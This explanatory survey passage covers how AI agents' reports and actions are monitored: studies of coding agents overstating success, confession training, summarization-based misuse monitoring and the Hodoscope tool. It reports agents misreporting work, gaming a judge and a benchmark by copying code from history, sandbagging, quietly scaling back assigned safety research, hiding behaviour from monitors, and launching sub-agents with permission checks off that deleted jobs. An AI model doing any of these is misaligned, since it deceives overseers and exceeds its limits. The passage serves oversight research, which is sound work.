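Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, looked for false or unsupported claims in the same SWE-chat collection. They started with cases where a developer challenged a claim and the agent admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. They compared the disputed claims with the agents' records and could classify 339 of them. A claim could belong to more than one category.

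| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent said all changes were in place, but some controls on the page still worked the old way |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when its own file listing showed 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for missing sound without having isolated it as the cause |
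| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new release healthy on the basis of a check of the old one |

In about a fifth of the claims (71), an agent said the code would handle a condition that it didn't. In one case, a database had to keep the same indexes, which speed up searches, in every table. Two tests passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But when a table already had a certain kind of key, the code stopped before creating the indexes. The deletion program fails in the same way. Its general rule is correct and its tests pass, but it misses one kind of record.

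A study of admitted errors is biased toward errors that developers notice and agents concede. Developers soon notice a fix that doesn't work, when the same error message returns. They are less likely to notice a wrong explanation for a bug that has gone away, or a missing record that nobody has looked up yet. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all false claims than of admitted ones. Yang and colleagues also left out 56 disputed claims because they couldn't determine from the records what had happened.

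They also drew a separate sample of sessions and checked one report from each, to get an estimate that doesn't depend on admissions. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. This rate is far above the 1.7% for pull requests, mainly because they checked individual claims against the agent's records, while Gong's team compared length, file types and wording. The 37.2% is not an estimate for coding agents in general, because the sessions come from developers who agreed to publish their logs. A further limitation is that one author labelled the reports before another checked the labels.

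### Checking a report claim by claim

The same researchers built FaithDetector on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It takes the report and the log of the work up to that point, picks out the checkable claims, and looks for evidence for each. The categories in the table guide the search. For example, when an agent claims success, FaithDetector checks whether the evidence covers everything the agent says it completed.

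On 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers just asked the same model to find unfaithful claims in the report, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The comparison doesn't show whether the categories or the step-by-step procedure caused the improvement, and the researchers warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors. FaithDetector still did much better than the lenient model in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, though the two studies used different models, claims and instructions.

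Like selective abstraction, FaithDetector checks only the claims in the text, so it misses omissions. Yang and colleagues note that rewarding an agent only for avoiding false claims would encourage it to say less. They suggest that evaluators test scoring methods on an overstated, an accurate and an overly cautious report of the same work, to check that only the accurate one scores well.

### Training models to confess

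A developer can also train a model to disclose its own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model is told to write a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions and goals its answer should have met, states whether the answer met each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer.

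In confession training, the model keeps whatever reward its answer earned, even if it admits that it cheated. This changes the incentive from the earlier spot-check calculation, where a writer who reported a fault lost the gain from approval. A company could undo that change by later training the model on whether its work was approved after the confession.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. The share of violations that went unconfessed is higher, because the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for instance, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed.

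In another experiment, OpenAI trained the model with a judge that was bad at counting words. The task was to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words, and the model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that honesty was the easier way to earn the reward. A judge can verify a specific admission about one sentence even if it can't count the words in every sentence.

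The argument depends on how well the judge understands the confession. Let c be the chance that the judge catches a false denial, and u the chance that it wrongly rejects a true confession. If every confession the judge accepts earns the same reward, honesty has the higher expected reward only when u < c. With the 4% chance of detection from the spot-check example, the judge would have to accept more than 96% of true confessions. That may be too much to expect with a confession such as "null timestamps coalesce to a 1900 sentinel". A model that predicts its judge well could also admit a trivial shortcut and leave out the serious one.

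Even an honest model will miss some of its own failures. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. A system that overlooked the effect of blank dates would list the seven-year rule among its goals and report that it had followed it. If it had hesitated over the blank dates, it could say so in the third part of the confession. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may honestly answer the questions it is asked and still not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about. They also found that the model was more likely after training to admit a failure and link it to a broken instruction, except in a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. There, it often admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it did so to avoid a restriction on its release.

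It isn't clear how well such training lasts or transfers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training changes the same model weights that do the ordinary work, which could in theory make the model worse at its tasks. Its alternative moves honest reporting to a small added component that is switched off while the model works. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a controlled study, describes models' disclosure of failures as unstable under reinforcement learning, a form of reward-based training. Smyth's team notes that OpenAI had earlier trained its o3 model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Those were ordinary reports rather than requested confessions, so the result doesn't show that confessions fail. The same review tasks would be a good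 test of confessions, because the agent would have to say whether it had followed the instruction to read every file.

### Reviewing the intent before the code

An honest report of what an agent did may still not explain what its user wanted. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests*, argue that finished code is an incomplete record of intent. It shows the solution the contributor chose, but usually not the designs they rejected, their reasons or the assumptions they never confirmed. If the code changes a blank date to 1900, a reviewer can't tell from the code whether someone at the company asked for that or the agent made it up.

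One proposal is for reviewers to judge the intent of a change before its code. The contributor's agent turns its log, code and tests into a short package that states the purpose, expected behaviour, constraints, evidence and open questions. The contributor checks the package and takes responsibility for it. The project's reviewers then decide whether they want the change. If they do, the project's own agent writes new code from the package. People still need to review that code in the usual way because it could contain a fault not described in the package.

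Zhang and Sun don't claim that this reduces the work of reviewing, and they consider it too cumbersome for small fixes. In a pilot, they prepared packages for seven small pull requests that projects had already accepted, and scored the packages themselves. In all seven cases, both the packages and the ordinary summaries conveyed the intent, but only the packages clearly linked claims to their sources. Six packages contained enough detail for an agent to write the code again. The seventh, for an update to a list of plug-ins, didn't preserve the exact entries.

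Constraints were the weakest part of the packages. They mostly repeated general ones, such as which files the change should affect, and rarely included what a particular project must avoid. For the deletion program, the contributor would have to write in the constraints that the program must not delete newer or undated records.

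## Summaries in working oversight systems

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that can operate a computer for tasks such as market research. The company then had to monitor far more activity for misuse than people could read. Most monitoring relies on classifiers, models that score single interactions for known kinds of harm. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, explains why Anthropic wanted more than classifiers. A request to click a button on a website may come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. Each request looks innocent, so the click farm can be detected only from the pattern across many requests.

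### From single interactions to a report on one user

Their system, published in February 2025, has four steps.

1. A model reads one interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. It writes a summary of a few hundred tokens that covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on that user's activity. The report breaks the activity down by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
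3. The model grades the harm, following written tiers with examples of each. The grade helps decide which reports a person should read.
4. A member of Anthropic's Safeguards team reads the report. A reviewer who agrees that it points to a violation then opens the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Users who broke the rules may get a warning or a ban.

The random sample matters because the model that drew the conclusion also chose the citations.

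This summariser gets a list of the main harms in advance, whereas the writer of a ledger never sees the rules. The summariser also has instructions to flag anything overtly harmful that isn't on the list. In practice, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list didn't cover.

As in the book experiment, the second step can't recover a fact that the first step dropped. This hardly matters for a click farm. If a user runs 300 fraudulent interactions and 2% of the summaries miss the fraud, the other 294 still show the pattern. But if a user tries once to buy a component for a bomb, and the summary of that interaction leaves it out, the report on the user will show nothing wrong and the reviewer will have no reason to open the original.

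### What the staff ratings measure

Safeguards staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, using real traffic and attacks staged by Anthropic's own testers. They rated each summary on a four-point scale for accuracy (it contained nothing invented) and completeness (it covered everything important). A rating of "Mostly" or better counted as good enough to decide whether the interaction was harmful. By that standard, 96% were accurate enough and 98% were complete enough.

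The company rated its own system, and the figures apply to one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. Newer models probably write better summaries, but they are also given longer tasks.

An average over all interactions is also a poor measure of performance on the harmful ones. If one interaction in 1,000 were harmful, a summariser that left out the harm every time could still score 99.9% for completeness. Harm was probably more common in the rated sample, because it included the staged attacks, but Sumers and colleagues don't give a separate figure for harmful interactions.

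The ratings don't cover the reports on users. Sumers and colleagues call those reports highly reliable, and they checked the model's harm grades against reviewers' verdicts. They measured precision (the share of flagged users who broke the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breakers the system flagged) but published neither number.

Even a high recall could mislead here, because the reviewers started from the same reports. Suppose 100 users break the rules, the reports reveal 60 of them, and the model flags 57 of those 60. A reviewer who reads the other 40 reports sees nothing wrong and opens no originals. Recall measured against the reviewers' verdicts is then 57 out of 60, or 95%, although the system has caught only 57% of the rule-breakers.

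To find the other 40, someone would have to read the original traffic of users whose reports look harmless. Sumers and colleagues say that reading unflagged traffic raises privacy concerns and is impractical at this scale. Anthropic could more easily count how many of its own testers the system flagged, since it already knows who they are, but this would measure misses only for the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

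Apart from the testers' activity, the most harmful behaviour the system found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. This finding is reassuring only to the extent that the system would have caught worse behaviour.

### Grouping actions instead of judging them

Anthropic's summariser starts with a list of harms but may go beyond it. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that starts without such a list and leaves a person to decide what counts as a problem.

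The tool, also called Hodoscope, splits agents' trajectories into single actions. A model describes each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for why. The model must leave out the names of files, libraries and projects, so that the same kind of action in two projects gets nearly the same description. A second model converts each description into a list of numbers, and the tool places the actions on a flat map where similar ones lie close together.

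Hodoscope then compares groups of trajectories, such as those of different models on the same test. For group g and a point p on the map, it computes

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \ne g} \hat f_{g'}(p)$$

where f̂_g(p) is how densely the group's actions cluster around p, and K is the number of groups. A high value means that this group does something much more often than the others. The reviewer clicks on points in such an area and reads the original actions.

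Zhong and colleagues found a previously unknown flaw this way in Commit0, a test in which agents must rewrite code removed from a project. The map for one model, MiniMax-M2.5, showed a cluster of commands for browsing the project's history. The removed code was still in that history, and the agent had copied it. After the maintainers fixed the flaw, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each.

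The researchers also measured how many actions a reviewer following the tool's suggested order would have to read before reaching the first confirmed problem. Besides Commit0, they used ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks an agent can pass only by cheating. They also used runs in which one model, working on the coding test SWE-bench, could look up future fixes.

| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
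|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Without summaries, the method was no better than random reading on SWE-bench. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the raw text made actions cluster by project or tool instead of by purpose. Summaries helped less on the other two tests, where they reduced the number of actions the reviewer had to read by only two and four. On ImpossibleBench, comparing groups helped far more than summaries did. The method also worked well when older, weaker models wrote and converted the summaries, with the first problem appearing at ranks 2, 2 and 4 on the three tests.

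These summaries work although they omit most of what a judge would need to reach a verdict. An invented line such as "browsed earlier versions, for information about past changes" would be accurate and sound harmless. Even the original command may not be enough. When the researchers showed one to Claude Opus 4.6, the model called it routine and recognised the problem only after they gave it a report on the exploit. Someone who knew what the test was supposed to measure had to connect the command to the exploit.

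The edit that breaks the deletion program would be hard to find on such a map. Its description might read "replaced missing values with a default, for preventing a crash", which would put it among many harmless edits. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaviour may not form a visible cluster if it occurs in only a few trajectories, and won't stand out if it is equally common in every group. A company with a single deletion program may also have no other group for comparison.

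### Finding a problem and ruling one out

A reviewer looking for problems needs only one good lead. If a summary points to the right place, the reviewer can confirm the problem in the original, and checking a false lead takes a few minutes. But a reviewer who wants to certify that nothing is wrong depends on every summary, including the ones that gave no reason to look further.

In the SWE-bench runs, 79 of the 4,006 actions by the model in question browsed the project's history. Suppose that the summaries are poor, and each one reveals a bad action with a probability of only 10%, independently of the others. If there are m bad actions, the chance that the summaries reveal at least one is

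$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^m$$

The reviewer has a 99.98% chance of finding a problem that involves 79 bad actions, but only a 10% chance of finding one that involves a single bad action. Suppose the reviewer initially thought there was a 10% chance of a problem, and then finds nothing. That probability drops to about 1 in 37,000 if the problem would have shown up in 79 actions, but only to 9.1% if it would have shown up in one.

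The first result is too optimistic because a summariser's errors aren't independent. A model that classifies browsing the history as routine might describe all 79 actions as routine.

Zhong and colleagues therefore don't offer their tool as a way to certify anything. They tested it on sets they already knew contained a problem, so a reviewer can't use the ranks to judge when it is safe to stop reading a set that may have none.

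Pointers can also narrow a search too much. The researchers gave model judges six examples of cheating that Hodoscope had helped them find, and set each judge's threshold so that it would falsely flag 5% of honest runs. With the examples, GPT-4.1 caught 43.7% of the cheating, up from 36.3%. But GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge, fell from 86% to 58%, perhaps because it concentrated on the six examples.

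*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) describes a monitoring failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifier for biological risks didn't run on conversations it collected from contractors. These conversations involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting for internal testing had turned off both the blocking of dangerous conversations and the records that would have marked them for review.

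Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the stored conversations. People read 62 of those that it had flagged as high-risk and that didn't come from testers, and found none that gave an attacker usable help. For the other conversations, the same conclusion depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses a dangerous one.

### The notebook

The Risk Report also describes a research project whose supervisors read summaries and still missed a change of plan. Anthropic asked several Claude agents to find training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misaligned, so that it behaves in ways its developer would object to. The agents worked on their own, shared one notebook and submitted datasets to an automatic scoring program. The researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and instead followed the scores, the datasets and the agents' summaries.

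In its reasoning, one agent objected that the task amounted to helping data get past safety monitoring. It accepted that this was legitimate research but stopped looking for new methods and only refined existing ones. It wrote this decision in the notebook, and later agents followed it. The scores still looked normal, but after three days someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found that the refusal had spread to several agents.

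The agents hadn't hidden anything, and all their summaries could have been accurate. "Refined two datasets and raised the score" is true whether or not the agent has given up on new methods. The researchers needed the agents to report what work they had decided not to do.

The lack of new methods could not prove a refusal either, because honest research can also go three days without a discovery. The reason for the slow progress was in the notebook. It would probably have come out sooner if each summary had required a line listing any part of the task that the agent had decided to skip, since these agents wrote their decision down openly.

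Anthropic argues in the Risk Report that agents holding back on safety research are unlikely to do critical harm. It says moderate delays aren't critical, severe ones would show up in the project's overall progress, and researchers stay sceptical of what models produce. The notebook case partly supports this, because somebody did notice the delay. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* replies that sceptical people still need something odd to prompt them to look, and steady scores don't provide it. The delay might also have been harder to notice if the researchers hadn't had a clear idea of how fast the work should go.

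The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, disputes how Anthropic classifies the case. The blogger considers the agents' objection reasonable, since the company was asking for new ways to make models misaligned, and attributes the failure to the process and perhaps to a lack of trust. The post argues that a model that wants to refuse should be free to do so openly, but agrees that quietly doing less than the task requires could become dangerous.

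The notebook was useful only because the agents wrote down their real reasons. Anthropic's training may have made this less likely in some models. In several training runs, a mistake let the program that calculated rewards see the model's private reasoning, which may teach a model to write reasoning that earns higher rewards. Anthropic estimates that the mistake affected 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and between 0.2% and 2.7% for other recent models. Mythos Preview was also noticeably better at hiding forbidden behaviour from monitors that could read its reasoning, and Anthropic believes the mistake contributed.

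### What has changed since 2025

Sumers and colleagues planned to extend their summaries to cyberattacks and to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and to automate the measurement of summary quality. Anthropic has also been extending the monitoring of its own agents. Its offline monitoring, which checks logs after the event, still had gaps at the time of the Risk Report. In one case, an employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one agent deleted a large number of unrelated jobs. The deletions alerted people to the problem, but the logs were too incomplete to establish what the agent had intended, and a summariser working from them would have had the same difficulty.

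On 31 August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that offline monitoring now covers most other uses of frontier agents inside the company. In the longer term, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with the company's published principles. At that scale, people will mostly read what a model selects, so the share of problems the model misses will matter even more than it did for computer use.

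One way to estimate that share is to plant known violations in the logs at regular intervals and count how many the system reports. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends such probes mainly to detect when a monitor has stopped working. They could have exposed the inactive biological classifier within days instead of eleven months. They could also have exposed the failure of filters meant to keep certain transcripts of deceptive model behaviour out of training data, which went unnoticed for several model generations. But a probe tests only for violations that someone has thought to plant, and the refusal in the notebook probably wouldn't have been among them.
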